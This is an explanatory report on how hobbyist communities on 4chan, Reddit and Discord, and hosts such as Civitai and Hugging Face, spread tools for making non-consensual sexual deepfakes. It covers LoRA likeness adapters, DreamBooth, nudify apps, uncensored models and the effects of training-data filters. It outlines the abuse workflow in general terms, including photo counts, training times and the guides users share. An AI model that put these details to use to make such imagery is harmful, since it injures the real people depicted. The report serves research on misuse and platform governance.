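# How hobbyist communities drive AI misuse capabilities, and how model-sharing platforms govern them

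## What are hobbyist model communities and model-sharing platforms?

Hobbyist model communities are loose groups of enthusiasts who modify generative AI models released by companies and share the results. They talk on forums and chat servers and keep their files on model hosts, which are platforms where users upload, find and download models. Hugging Face and Civitai are the best known. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) treats uploads by outside users as the defining feature of such a platform. The image generator Midjourney does not meet this definition because its users can type requests but cannot easily upload or download their own modified versions of the model.

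Gorwa and Veale trace hobbyists' model sharing back to programmers who emailed each other customisation files for the Unix operating system and posted software on bulletin boards. Unlike most earlier uploads, such as a single image, a shared image model lets everyone who downloads it make as many images as they like.

Most of this activity is lawful, but some of it causes serious harm. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) here means sexual images of a real person made with AI without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated material. Hobbyists also share uncensored models, which are language models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests.

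### Open-weight models and LoRA adapters

Developers train a generative model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output resembles the training examples. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter. The term is broader than "open source", since many of these models do not carry a true open-source licence.

Two releases from 2022 show the difference that open weights make. OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 only as an online service, so the company could filter requests, suspend accounts and keep changing the system. Four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion along with a filter for explicit images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) recounts that users who had downloaded the system could turn the filter off, and points out that nobody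 can effectively enforce terms of use on a model that runs on a stranger's computer.

Stable Diffusion is a base model, a general model that a developer releases and others adapt into variants. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as paintings in one style. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, so each variant is a file as large as the base model.

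In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a training method that needs fewer computing resources. They tested it on language models, but it also works for image models. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers, x, by a large grid of weights, the matrix W. Low-rank adaptation leaves W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which changes the layer's output from Wx to Wx + BAx. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only the numbers in B and A.

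Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs:

- The original matrix W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters.
- At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers.
- The adapter for this layer therefore has 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the original.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general rule that an adapter's parameter count is its rank times the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. The full matrix's count is the inputs times the outputs, so adapters save more parameters in larger layers.

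The method gives up some flexibility. BA is again a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, but it can shift the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a particular task needs few directions, and their tests supported this. On GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. In one configuration, the file for an adapted GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

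A LoRA adapter is such an add-on file, and it is the main thing image hobbyists trade. A user can keep hundreds of them beside one base model and swap between them. Their small size also makes adapters hard to withdraw, because anyone with a copy can still use it after the host deletes the original and can quickly upload it elsewhere. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but the person distributing it can leave others to host that large file, and those hosts may have no connection with the misuse. All of this applies to the likeness model, a model or adapter made to depict one identifiable real person.

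### From developer to victim

Kamachee and colleagues map the supply chain for sexual deepfake videos, and its outline also applies to still images. A developer such as Alibaba or Stability AI releases a base model, which becomes available on a hosting platform. Modifiers download it, fine-tune it for sexual content or a particular person's likeness, and upload the variant. Other modifiers then alter that variant, so a model may go through several rounds of changes before anyone uses it for abuse.

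Application builders then put these variants behind a simple interface. A nudify app, for example, turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image, and its customers need no technical skill. People with more skill can download a model and generate images on their own machines. Either way, the images may end up on X, on the anonymous message board 4chan or on Civitai itself. The person depicted took no part in any of these steps and often does not know they happened.

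Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosts the critical bottlenecks in this chain because there are few of them. In October 2025 they searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators released in 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and found ten model families. Adapters, further down the chain, are far more numerous, with thousands for video models on Civitai alone. But developers and hosts can't control copies that modifiers already hold, so modifiers can offer a variant on another host after one removes it.

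### The main hosts

Some hosts only store model files, while others also run models for their users, which gives them more control over how the models are used. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check each request and result before the user receives anything. A company that only supplies the file knows very little about what happens after someone downloads it.

An early dispute at Hugging Face began in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Visitors could download it or try it on the site. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first suggested the file could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demo and the one-click deployment. Gorwa and Veale report that the staff eventually blocked access to the model completely.

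**Hugging Face** began in New York in 2016 as a chatbot start-up and became the standard repository for machine learning, used by universities and large companies as much as by amateurs. Gorwa and Veale counted over 300,000 model repositories there in August 2023. By July 2026 there were more than 2.9 million, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics. The website AI World calculated that the first million took more than 1,000 days from March 2022 and the second million only 335. Hugging Face also has 1.5 million Spaces, which are demos that run a model in the browser, so people with no technical knowledge can use models that would otherwise take some effort to set up.

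**Civitai**, founded in 2022, specialises in image and video models and is much more of a social site, with comments, reactions and contests. It had an estimated six million accounts by the end of 2024, though some of those will have been bots, duplicates or people who never came back. The estimate combines about 3 million registered users in November 2023 with the 3.2 million new users that Civitai's own transparency report counted during 2024. The 2023 figure appears in both Best of AI's *Andreessen Horowitz backs Civitai, a generative AI content marketplace* (2023) and *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023), and the latter adds that some 7,000 people were joining each day. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) gives the same figure for November 2024, which appears to be a year out of date.

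By 2024, Civitai did much more than store files, according to the same transparency report. That year users downloaded models and other resources 291.4 million times, created 599.6 million images or videos on the site, and trained 445,600 LoRA adapters there. Image and video generation brought in about 80% of the company's revenue, and training another 15%. Users published only 320,300 resources of all kinds that year, so many of the adapters trained on Civitai probably never appeared in its public catalogue.

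*The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a marketing page from Civitai's competitor Sogni, describes a split in April 2026 that moved Civitai's full catalogue and mature content to a sister site. Civitai's weekly changelogs, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), confirm that the two sites exist and overlap. Since November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover on each site, while the downloadable files stay the same.

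**GitHub** is a general platform for software code that opened in 2008 and has belonged to Microsoft since 2018. It stores models but does not run them for visitors. It hosted many of the early tools for making sexual deepfakes, and Kamachee and colleagues report that model distribution gradually shifted to Civitai and Hugging Face. Smaller hosts such as PixAI and Tensor.art cater to image makers. Gorwa and Veale's November 2023 survey also lists a peer-to-peer system with no content policy and no identifiable jurisdiction.

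Much of the conversation happens outside the sites that host models. On Reddit, enthusiasts compare base models and recommend which ones to use. People have taken training data from 4chan and posted finished images there. Enthusiasts also coordinate on Discord, a chat service built around group servers. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, an article from the technology news site 404 Media, reports that Civitai users organised on Discord in May 2025 to copy models that Civitai was about to remove. A hosting site's moderators have no authority over the Discord servers where people arrange to save the files they delete.

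### Who the hobbyists are

There is no census of these communities. Ghosh and colleagues observe that people on such platforms make and consume both the images and the tools that produce them. In remarks carried by the newsletter AIPressRoom, Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, said that the vast majority of the platform's users are LoRA enthusiasts who want to express themselves through AI art, though he has an obvious interest in describing them that way.

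Better evidence comes from Civitai's bounties, which are paid public requests for a model, adapter or image. Users compete for a reward in Buzz, the site's currency, which sells at 1,000 to the dollar. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. People asked for fictional characters, clothing, scenery, artistic styles, logos and T-shirt designs. By Civitai's image ratings, 43% of the bounties involved adult or graphic content. The researchers confirmed that 323 bounties, just under 7%, requested a deepfake of a real person, sexual or otherwise.

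More than nine in ten of these customers were not asking for a real person's likeness. This is evidence, though not proof, that most hobbyist work is lawful, since adult imagery of invented people is generally legal. A request for a cartoon character may still infringe copyright, and bounties are only a small part of the site. They are also public, so people with something to hide have good reason not to post them.

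The people who use finished tools may also want different things from the people who build them. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face that recorded visitors' requests without generating any images, and most of the requests were sexual. A community of makers with mainly harmless interests can therefore still supply tools to people who want them for other purposes.

### Diffusion, friction and displacement

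Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability to more people, at lower cost and with less skill required. Before 2022, making a convincing fake nude took either time and Photoshop experience or considerable technical expertise with early AI tools. Kamachee and colleagues describe how open base models, and then the software hobbyists built around them, made most of that time and expertise unnecessary. Few people who now make such images could have trained a model themselves.

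Measures against misuse try to slow or reverse this process by adding friction, meaning extra time, skill, money or risk for anyone who seeks the capability. Deleting a model from a popular host adds friction even if a copy survives, because the next person must first find out that it exists and where to get it. Displacement occurs when banned material or activity moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. A ban can cause both friction and displacement. Every file from a banned collection might turn up on another site within weeks, but fewer people could still end up using those files if the new site is harder to find, less convenient or more likely to get them into trouble.

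## How do enthusiasts turn a released model into a tool for abuse?

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, anyone who downloaded it could make sexual images of invented people. It was much worse at depicting a particular person, and running it took some patience with code. Kamachee and colleagues note that the first people to misuse it mostly made images of celebrities. Within months, hobbyists had fixed most of the model's limitations. Each worked on one part of the problem and published the result, and hardly any of them needed to understand the whole.

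### From a release to an app

Training a base model is the largest cost, and the developer's release removes it. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web that included pornography and some CSAM. People who downloaded the weights got, for free, a model that could already draw skin, light and bodies. Earlier face-swap programs could only put one person's face on an existing picture of someone else.

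Personalisation followed a month later, in September 2022, when the release of DreamBooth let users teach an image model one particular subject from three to five photographs. The training ties the subject to a new label, which the user can include in a description of any scene. Abusers therefore no longer needed a famous target. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a few pictures from social media or a school yearbook were enough.

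LoRA adapters do the same job, and after one hobbyist has trained a likeness model, everyone who downloads it can skip the training. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamBooth and LoRA as standard tools in the communities that make NCII. Celebrities remained the easiest targets for a while, because good results often took more pictures than DreamBooth's minimum. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research that put the requirement at 20 or more clear photographs.

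Other hobbyists focus on sexual content instead of faces, fine-tuning a base model on explicit images until it produces them more reliably than the original. A user can load this variant together with a likeness model, even if the two makers have never spoken and the maker of the likeness model used only clothed photographs. Cui and colleagues collected 1,451 models that 4chan users had linked to and whose publishers openly described them as sexual. Of these, 864 were adapters that each targeted one identifiable person. The rest covered a type of scene or a group of people with some shared characteristic.

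These files are little use to people who cannot write code, so hobbyists also built graphical programs in which a user picks a base model, adds adapters and types a description. Some of these programs also let the user mark part of a photograph for the model to redraw, a technique called inpainting. Many nudify apps use it for their "undress" function. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) points out that Photoshop offers the same technique as "generative fill".

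A newcomer still has to choose among thousands of files and settings. Experienced users make this faster by writing guides and sharing workflows, which are saved arrangements of models and settings. Cui and colleagues found links to two complete guides on 4chan's Adult Requests board, where people asked for sexual images and others supplied them. One guide covered making such images of real people. The other was a general tutorial for Wan, a video model from Alibaba, and its author had not written it for that purpose. Much of it was about speed, and its advice cut the time needed to generate a clip on consumer hardware from 50 minutes to 5, which helps abusers as much as other users.

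Nudify apps spare users the remaining work of getting hardware, installing software and learning to use it. Some charge as little as six cents an image. Qiwei and colleagues report that many of these apps are wrappers around open-source research code. Kamachee and colleagues cite figures from the research firm Graphika showing that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, about a year after Stable Diffusion appeared. The market existed before Stable Diffusion. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that DeepNude, an undressing program from 2019, already had more than 95,000 active users.

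Some abusers can use ordinary face-swap apps instead of apps made for the purpose. Daffalla and colleagues used AI-generated pictures to test 155 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's stores. They found that 70% had no technical safeguard against putting a face on a nude body, though none of the 155 advertised itself as a nudify app. Face-swapping is older than Stable Diffusion, so some of these apps may not build on the work of the hobbyists described here, but they take no more skill to use than a nudify app.

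### What Flux and Wan changed

Hobbyists have to repeat some of this work when a new base model comes out. Flux, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, could not use adapters made for Stable Diffusion, so hobbyists had to train new ones. But they already had the methods, much of the software and an audience. By early 2026, Flux was the base for 29.5% of the 4,216 fine-tuned models that Cui and colleagues found through 4chan, second to the 35.9% based on SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion.

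Alibaba's Wan 2.x models, which spread through 2025 and into 2026, can animate a single photograph from a typed description. Abusers therefore don't need a likeness model of the person in it, which image-makers needed DreamBooth to create. Cui and colleagues saw the effect when they compared celebrities with other targets. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the AI-generated images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those showing other people, a gap they attribute to the large supply of celebrity adapters. Wan's share varied much less, at 61.0% of celebrity videos and 70.7% of the others.

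Generating video still takes more memory and money than generating images. Cui and colleagues report that the image model SDXL requires 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the video model Wan 2.1 requires 24 gigabytes, more than many home computers have. On a paid online service, a clip from a recent Wan model costs about 17 times as much as an image.

Even so, video has caught on quickly. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports interviews, conducted between April and August 2025, with 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Nine had tried video, and the general view was that it was expensive and looked poor. Between late January and early March 2026, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people on the Adult Requests board, 34% of which were videos. The interviewees and the 4chan users were different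 groups, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how quickly video caught on.

### Who does the work

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines 282,154 comments from another 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, all from June to November 2025. It identifies three roles on 4chan: creators, who post finished images; educators, who share tools and answer technical questions; and requesters, who ask for images, tools or help. Promoters, who advertise nudify apps, were more prominent on Reddit. The labels describe what a person does in a particular comment, so someone can be a requester in June and a creator in October.

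Educators wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan comments, but they gave people whose requests had failed another option. Of 17,702 requests for an image, only 0.4% received one in reply. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for tools to make images independently. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that people who don't receive an image either learn to make one themselves or turn to a commercial app.

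Cui and colleagues found a much higher success rate, 22.6% of 16,876 requests. They studied a board set up for requests and counted any sexual image in the same thread whose face matched the request, whereas Medeiros and colleagues looked for direct replies. Most requests in both studies went unfulfilled.

Some users did learn to make images. Medeiros and colleagues followed 172 named users who posted images, of whom 71 had first appeared in another role. Forty of those 71 had dealt with an educator before posting their first image. This is consistent with teaching producing new creators, but doesn't prove that it does. The 40 may have been the keenest members, who would have learned anyway, and the researchers give no matching figure for users who spoke to educators and never made an image. The analysis also covers only named accounts, which wrote less than 5% of the comments.

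In one exchange in the study, a user asked how to make sexual images of people they knew. Another replied that the guide at the top of the thread would work with the girl's pictures instead of a celebrity's, and claimed to have made an adapter of every girl they knew.

Cui and colleagues identified 61 named accounts on the Adult Requests board that had each posted at least five sexual images or videos of real people. Together they had posted about a fifth of the total, and one had posted 780. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice, including how to train adapters. Since about 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, nobody knows how many other prolific makers there were, or whether some of the named ones also posted anonymously.

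After the board closed in May 2026, some of the technical discussion continued elsewhere on the site. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, published that September with the American Sunlight Project, tracked 4chan's Technology board from 20 May to 8 September. It found more than 36,000 posts containing at least one of 41 terms for AI image-making. Such posts increased in late June and spiked in early August. Users shared dozens of guides, most of which listed links to AI tools, instructions for running them offline and collections of adapters. The links in matching posts most often led to GitHub, Hugging Face, a text-hosting site, a repository of research papers and an anonymous file host.

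The 41 terms also matched plenty of harmless conversation, so the 36,000 posts can't be read as a count of abuse. Open Measures attributes only part of the increase to people who wanted sexual images. The guides rarely mentioned NCII, so a moderator who read only the guide would often see an ordinary tutorial, but people who said they wanted to make NCII regularly replied in the threads where users posted the guides.

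### What the contributors want

Mink and colleagues recruited mainly from an online community that forbids NCII, so most of their 28 interviewees made AI erotica and said they avoided real people's likenesses. Eleven had coded before and eight worked in the tech industry, but only three had formal education in AI. Many wanted material for tastes that existing pornography did not serve. Others liked the technical challenge, hoped to earn money, enjoyed the community or objected to what they saw as censorship.

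Some participants first became curious when a mainstream chatbot refused a request. One joined several communities just to learn how to train a model on a character of their own, and the most talented people they found there were making sexual content.

Three participants said they had made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and a fourth mentioned a friend who had. The targets were people they knew, celebrities and strangers. They said they did it for sexual gratification, out of boredom, for status in the community and for payment. Some insisted that nobody was hurt, while others presented it as a kind of security work. They used nudify services, face-swapping and some of the same methods as the other interviewees, including fine-tuning. One of the three retracted the admission when the interviewer began asking about personal boundaries.

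The interviews show that someone can belong to a community that bans non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), learn from its members and still make NCII. Three people from a sample of 28 are too few to show how common this is, and any of the others who had done the same had good reason not to say so.

The most active makers on 4chan were motivated by reputation and the chance to attract paying customers, according to Cui and colleagues' reading of their posts. Some makers also asked requesters for the target's name and their relationship to her, and said they were more likely to pick requests that included these details.

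In a 2025 paper, Michelle Ding and Harini Suresh called this supply chain a "malicious technical ecosystem." The name accurately describes what the supply chain produces, but it is less accurate for the people who contribute to it. Many of them are solving their own problems, such as slow rendering or an inconsistent cartoon character, and publish their solutions where anyone can use them. Academics contribute too. Qiwei and colleagues cite research on one prominent deepfake site, where users shared tools whose code pages referred to 43 academic papers.

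Ding and colleagues later mapped eleven kinds of technology that support NCII, including training datasets, search engines and payment processors. Very few of these exist only for abuse, so a rule aimed at people who intend harm would miss many people whose work makes abuse easier.

### How much comes from the developer?

If hobbyists can add whatever a base model lacks, what the developer leaves out should matter little. Stability AI's releases were a rough, unintended test of this. Its 1.x models were trained on web images with little filtering. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company filtered adult images out of the training data. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details about sexual material in the training data.

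For each version, Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants on Civitai tagged for sexual content and reported their ratio to the other variants. The last column shows the approximate number of other variants, which is the count divided by the ratio.

| Version | First release | Filtering of adult images | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per 100 others | Other variants (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
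| 1.x | August 2022 | Little | 37,075 | 49 | 75,700 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Yes | 186 | 20 | 930 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Not reported | 19,015 | 69 | 27,600 |

Searches for finished images gave a similar result. Three sexual search terms returned 128 hits for 2.x, at least 179,345 for 1.x and more than 300,000 for SDXL.

The filtered model, 2.x, had about one two-hundredth as many sexual variants as 1.x, mostly because hobbyists avoided it for every purpose. It also had roughly one eightieth as many non-sexual variants. If its users had made sexual variants at the same rate as users of 1.x, there would have been about 456 of them instead of 186. The people who did adapt 2.x were less inclined to make sexual content, which explains only a factor of about 2.5.

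The filter may also have caused 2.0's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues found a Reddit user who wrote that 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". But another user complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, which would have put off people with no interest in nudity. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's architecture or the community's preferences may have contributed.

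The head start of 1.x is a better explanation than the model's age, since 2.x came out only three months after 1.x and eight months before SDXL. Hobbyists had already begun building on 1.x when 2.x was released in November 2022, and they had little reason to start again with a model they liked less.

The return of sexual content with SDXL is weaker evidence that the filter worked than it seems. Stability AI did not say what it had trained SDXL on. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to using sexual images, but they base this largely on the rise in sexual use, so that rise can't also serve as separate proof that the training data caused it.

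An older case supports the filter explanation. Ding and colleagues report that DeepNude could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women.

Filtering the training data probably made Stable Diffusion 2.x considerably less useful for sexual images and so drove many hobbyists away. They could easily have fine-tuned the missing content back in, but very few did. It is less clear that the filter prevented any non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because people who wanted to make it could keep using 1.x, which they already had. The same filter would probably have achieved more in August 2022, before an unfiltered version was in circulation.

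### The video models

Wan complicates this account. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering inappropriate material out of the training data, yet Wan still became the leading model for sexual video. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filter was not a strong safeguard. The filter may also have worked reasonably well, with hobbyists then training the sexual content back in, as many people will do for a model they like. Tests of the original, unaltered model would help distinguish these explanations. Alibaba did not answer the researchers' questions about its filter.

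To find out which video models people use for sexual content, Kamachee and colleagues searched in November 2025 for the names of ten model families they had found on Hugging Face. On three sexual subreddits, Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% of the hits and Wan for 40%. Among sexual models on Civitai and a site that archives its files, Wan accounted for 62% and Tencent's HunyuanVideo for 16%. Wan also produced 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai that they could assign to a model. A few models dominate all three counts, though the leading model is different on Reddit.

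Their claim that certain models are used disproportionately for sexual content has less support. Wan accounted for 94% of sexual videos on Civitai, but also for 91% of non-sexual ones, so its share mostly reflects its general popularity. They also name Lightricks' LTX-Video, which accounted for a larger share of sexual models than of other models (5.9% against 2.5%). But it accounted for a far smaller share of sexual videos than of other videos, and the Reddit searches showed the same.

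Search counts have other weaknesses. A hit is a listing or a mention, so it doesn't show how many people used the model or what they made. Searches for short names such as "Wan" can return unrelated results. The researchers looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups but couldn't count anything on most of them, so the counts leave out private groups.

Most importantly, sexual content is only a proxy for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), since it includes cartoons and invented people. Kamachee and colleagues used this proxy because searching for NCII itself carries legal and ethical risks. Civitai had also banned likeness models six months before they counted the video models, which makes its catalogue an even less direct guide to the abuse of real people.

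Cui and colleagues avoided the largest of these problems by starting from sexual images and videos of real people on 4chan. They ran the files through a commercial detector that estimates which model made each one. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. Among images, it attributed 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. The image figures exclude photographs in which only the clothing had changed, because the detector often misclassified those as real. All these figures are the detector's estimates for one board over 41 days, but the Wan result is consistent with the search counts.

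This kind of abuse does not require open weights. In the 4chan comments that Medeiros and colleagues studied, users mentioned Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, slightly more often than Stable Diffusion. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor on a large scale to make sexual images of real people. By one estimate that Kamachee and colleagues cite, it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. xAI supplied both the model and the interface, and users needed no adapters or guides. The company could also change or withdraw the feature for everyone at once, as OpenAI could with DALL-E 2.

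For open-weight models, developers have to act before release. They can filter the training data and, after training, try to remove the model's ability to make sexual images. Some researchers are working on ways to make this removal hard for hobbyists to undo. In one experiment that Kamachee and colleagues describe, an image model treated this way resisted up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images but could still learn from harmless ones. A little fine-tuning can partly reverse most other removal methods.

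To learn how well a model will resist misuse, a developer therefore has to fine-tune it for sexual content, as hobbyists will, and see what it produces. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for all ten video model families and found no mention of such a test. They asked all ten developers for more information, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied. Their brief reply said that they had done some filtering and some testing for sexual content, but gave no details of either.

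## What do these communities make, and what rewards them?

Hobbyists on Civitai mostly make fictional characters, art styles and adult images of invented people. They also published tens of thousands of likeness models of real people before the site banned such models in May 2025. Several research teams copied Civitai's public records before the ban. Those records show what makers published while a large host allowed these models, and what they received in return.

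### Likeness models before the ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) collected records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. LoRA adapters made up 80% of the models. The average model had about 430 downloads, but the 100 most popular accounted for almost a tenth of all downloads. Of those 100, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups.

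Many of the "celebrities" were not famous in the usual sense. Uploaders had also tagged 1,165 of the models with Instagram, 504 with YouTube, 317 with Twitch and 287 with TikTok, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The count leaves out likeness models that carried other tags or were shared privately. It also covers only the models, not the images people made with them. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what people did with the files after downloading them.

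Few uploaders advertised a sexual purpose. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the more explicit words. The tags are also a poor guide to what a model can do once someone pairs it with a sexual variant.

Hawkins and colleagues then examined a smaller group by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, dropped those with few downloads and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They labelled 2,083 as likeness models (their counts for the two base models add up to 2,081), and 96% of these depicted women. Because of the download cutoff, the 96% describes models that people actually downloaded.

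Civitai hosted all but about 200 of these likeness models. Adapters depicting real people made up 11% of its Stable Diffusion adapters in the group and 35% of its Flux adapters. The share was 44% among Flux adapters uploaded in December 2024, four months after Flux came out.

Training a likeness model took little material or time. Makers of some popular models reported using around 200 photographs, but many reported using only 20. One video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, presumably not counting the time needed to collect photographs and test the result. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from model descriptions and tutorials and did not train any models themselves. They describe the hardware as consumer-grade, and makers without it could pay to train on Civitai's machines.

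### What the two hosts' terms allowed

Hugging Face's content policy prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the model pages they examined, and concluded that all the likeness models on Hugging Face probably broke this rule. 404 Media, however, found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited a model of a real person. The two readings differ on whether a model file itself counts as content that represents someone, or only the images made with it do.

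Civitai's terms were more permissive. They banned any mature or suggestive portrayal of a real person and let people ask for the removal of their likeness, but they did not ban likeness models. An uploader could comply by choosing clothed example pictures. The description of one model of an adult performer said that training on explicit images made nudity more likely in its output. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole. The rule covered the pictures displayed with the model, but Civitai could not control the images people made after downloading it.

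### How large a part of the catalogue?

The number of models tagged "Celebrity" doesn't show what share of all models depict real people. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier estimate of that share. It covers all 87,042 models and 2.7 million images on the site up to 15 December 2023. Of those models, 13,516, or about 15.5%, carried Civitai's own flag for a real person. The paper also gives a higher figure of 23.5%, based on tags, but those tags include "realism" and "model", which fit invented people just as well, so the flag is the better measure.

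*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in January 2025, with 40.6 million images and 231,252 models, of which 221,304 were adapters.

| Study | Records up to | Method | Likeness models | Share of catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Civitai's flag, all models | 13,516 | 15.5% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | "Celebrity" tag, all models | 34,439 | Not reported |
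| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Civitai's flag, adapters only | 33,804 | 15.3% |

The two counts from around the end of 2024 used different labels but came out within 2% of each other, which is some evidence that neither label is badly wrong. The number of likeness models grew about two and a half times in 13 months, but so did the whole catalogue. Their share therefore hardly changed, though it could have fallen and recovered between the two snapshots. Hawkins and colleagues noticed a jump in uploads in August 2024 and suggest that Flux opened a new era for likeness models. Uploads reached almost 2,400 a month by December, but much of the longer-term rise matches the growth of the site.

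Likeness models were less popular than others. In 2023 they averaged 582 downloads each, compared with 1,539 for the rest of the catalogue, and people had posted an average of 11 images made with each, compared with 28. Wei and colleagues call them niche for this reason. They extracted 8,297 different names from the models' descriptions, so probably many of these models served the admirers of a single person. Most of those named worked in entertainment, and few were politicians.

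The demand for adult content was much broader. Wagner and Cetinic found that it rose from 41% of posted images in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. They appear to count every image rated above Civitai's lowest level as adult, including those rated at a level that covers revealing clothes and light gore, so the 80% is not a measure of pornography. The automatic classifiers behind the ratings also tend to rate images of women as more explicit than comparable images of men. In a sample of about 40,000 images, women outnumbered men six to one.

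Rules about real people do not cover everything that helps someone make NCII. Wagner and Cetinic list the 30 most downloaded adapters of all kinds. Many add detail or fix common flaws, such as badly drawn hands, while several depict sexual anatomy or poses. One, whose name refers to undressing people, has more than 360,000 downloads, over 800 times the average for a "Celebrity" model. It depicts nobody in particular, so a ban on likeness models would not remove it.

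Some sexual material enters the models through captioning software. Training an adapter requires a caption for each picture, and makers often let a program write them. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning program for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models. More than 70% of these had captions in the vocabulary of an anime image board, which has many explicit terms and few for subjects such as nature. Among models of real people, 42.6% had at least some tags from this vocabulary. A tag may describe something as harmless as a red dress, but a maker who accepts the program's captions may be training a model of a real person with terms meant for erotic cartoons.

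Later counts cover more hosts but include fewer models of real people. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) used data up to May 2026 and found 23,947 image models on eight hosts whose listings openly advertised a harmful use. They counted a use as harmful if at least one of seven hosts prohibited or restricted it, so 38% of the models were included partly or wholly for infringing intellectual property, and 76% for sexual content, much of it legal. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person.

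This does not show that likeness models had nearly disappeared, because Wang and colleagues searched for words taken from the hosts' policies. Such a search could easily miss a model named only after its subject. They also counted each version and each copy on another host as a separate model, which raises the total. Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face in December 2025 by searching for words associated with abuse. Some of those words are ordinary descriptions, and the researchers accept that a match does not prove what a model is for.

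### Buzz, tips and leaderboards

Most models on Civitai are free to download. CTPwiki's *CivitAI* describes the work behind them as a "labour of love" by anime fans and computer enthusiasts, and says the company turns that work into capital. Civitai rewards makers mainly with Buzz, its site currency.

Users can tip Buzz to the maker of a model or image they like. They can also earn small amounts through everyday activity, such as following other users, reacting to images or making the first post of the day. According to Civitai's *Buzz changes*, the idea was to let people who helped build the community use its paid services for free. The company briefly cut the reward for the first post of the day from 25 Buzz to 10 if the post contained only adult images, then went back to giving the same reward for all content.

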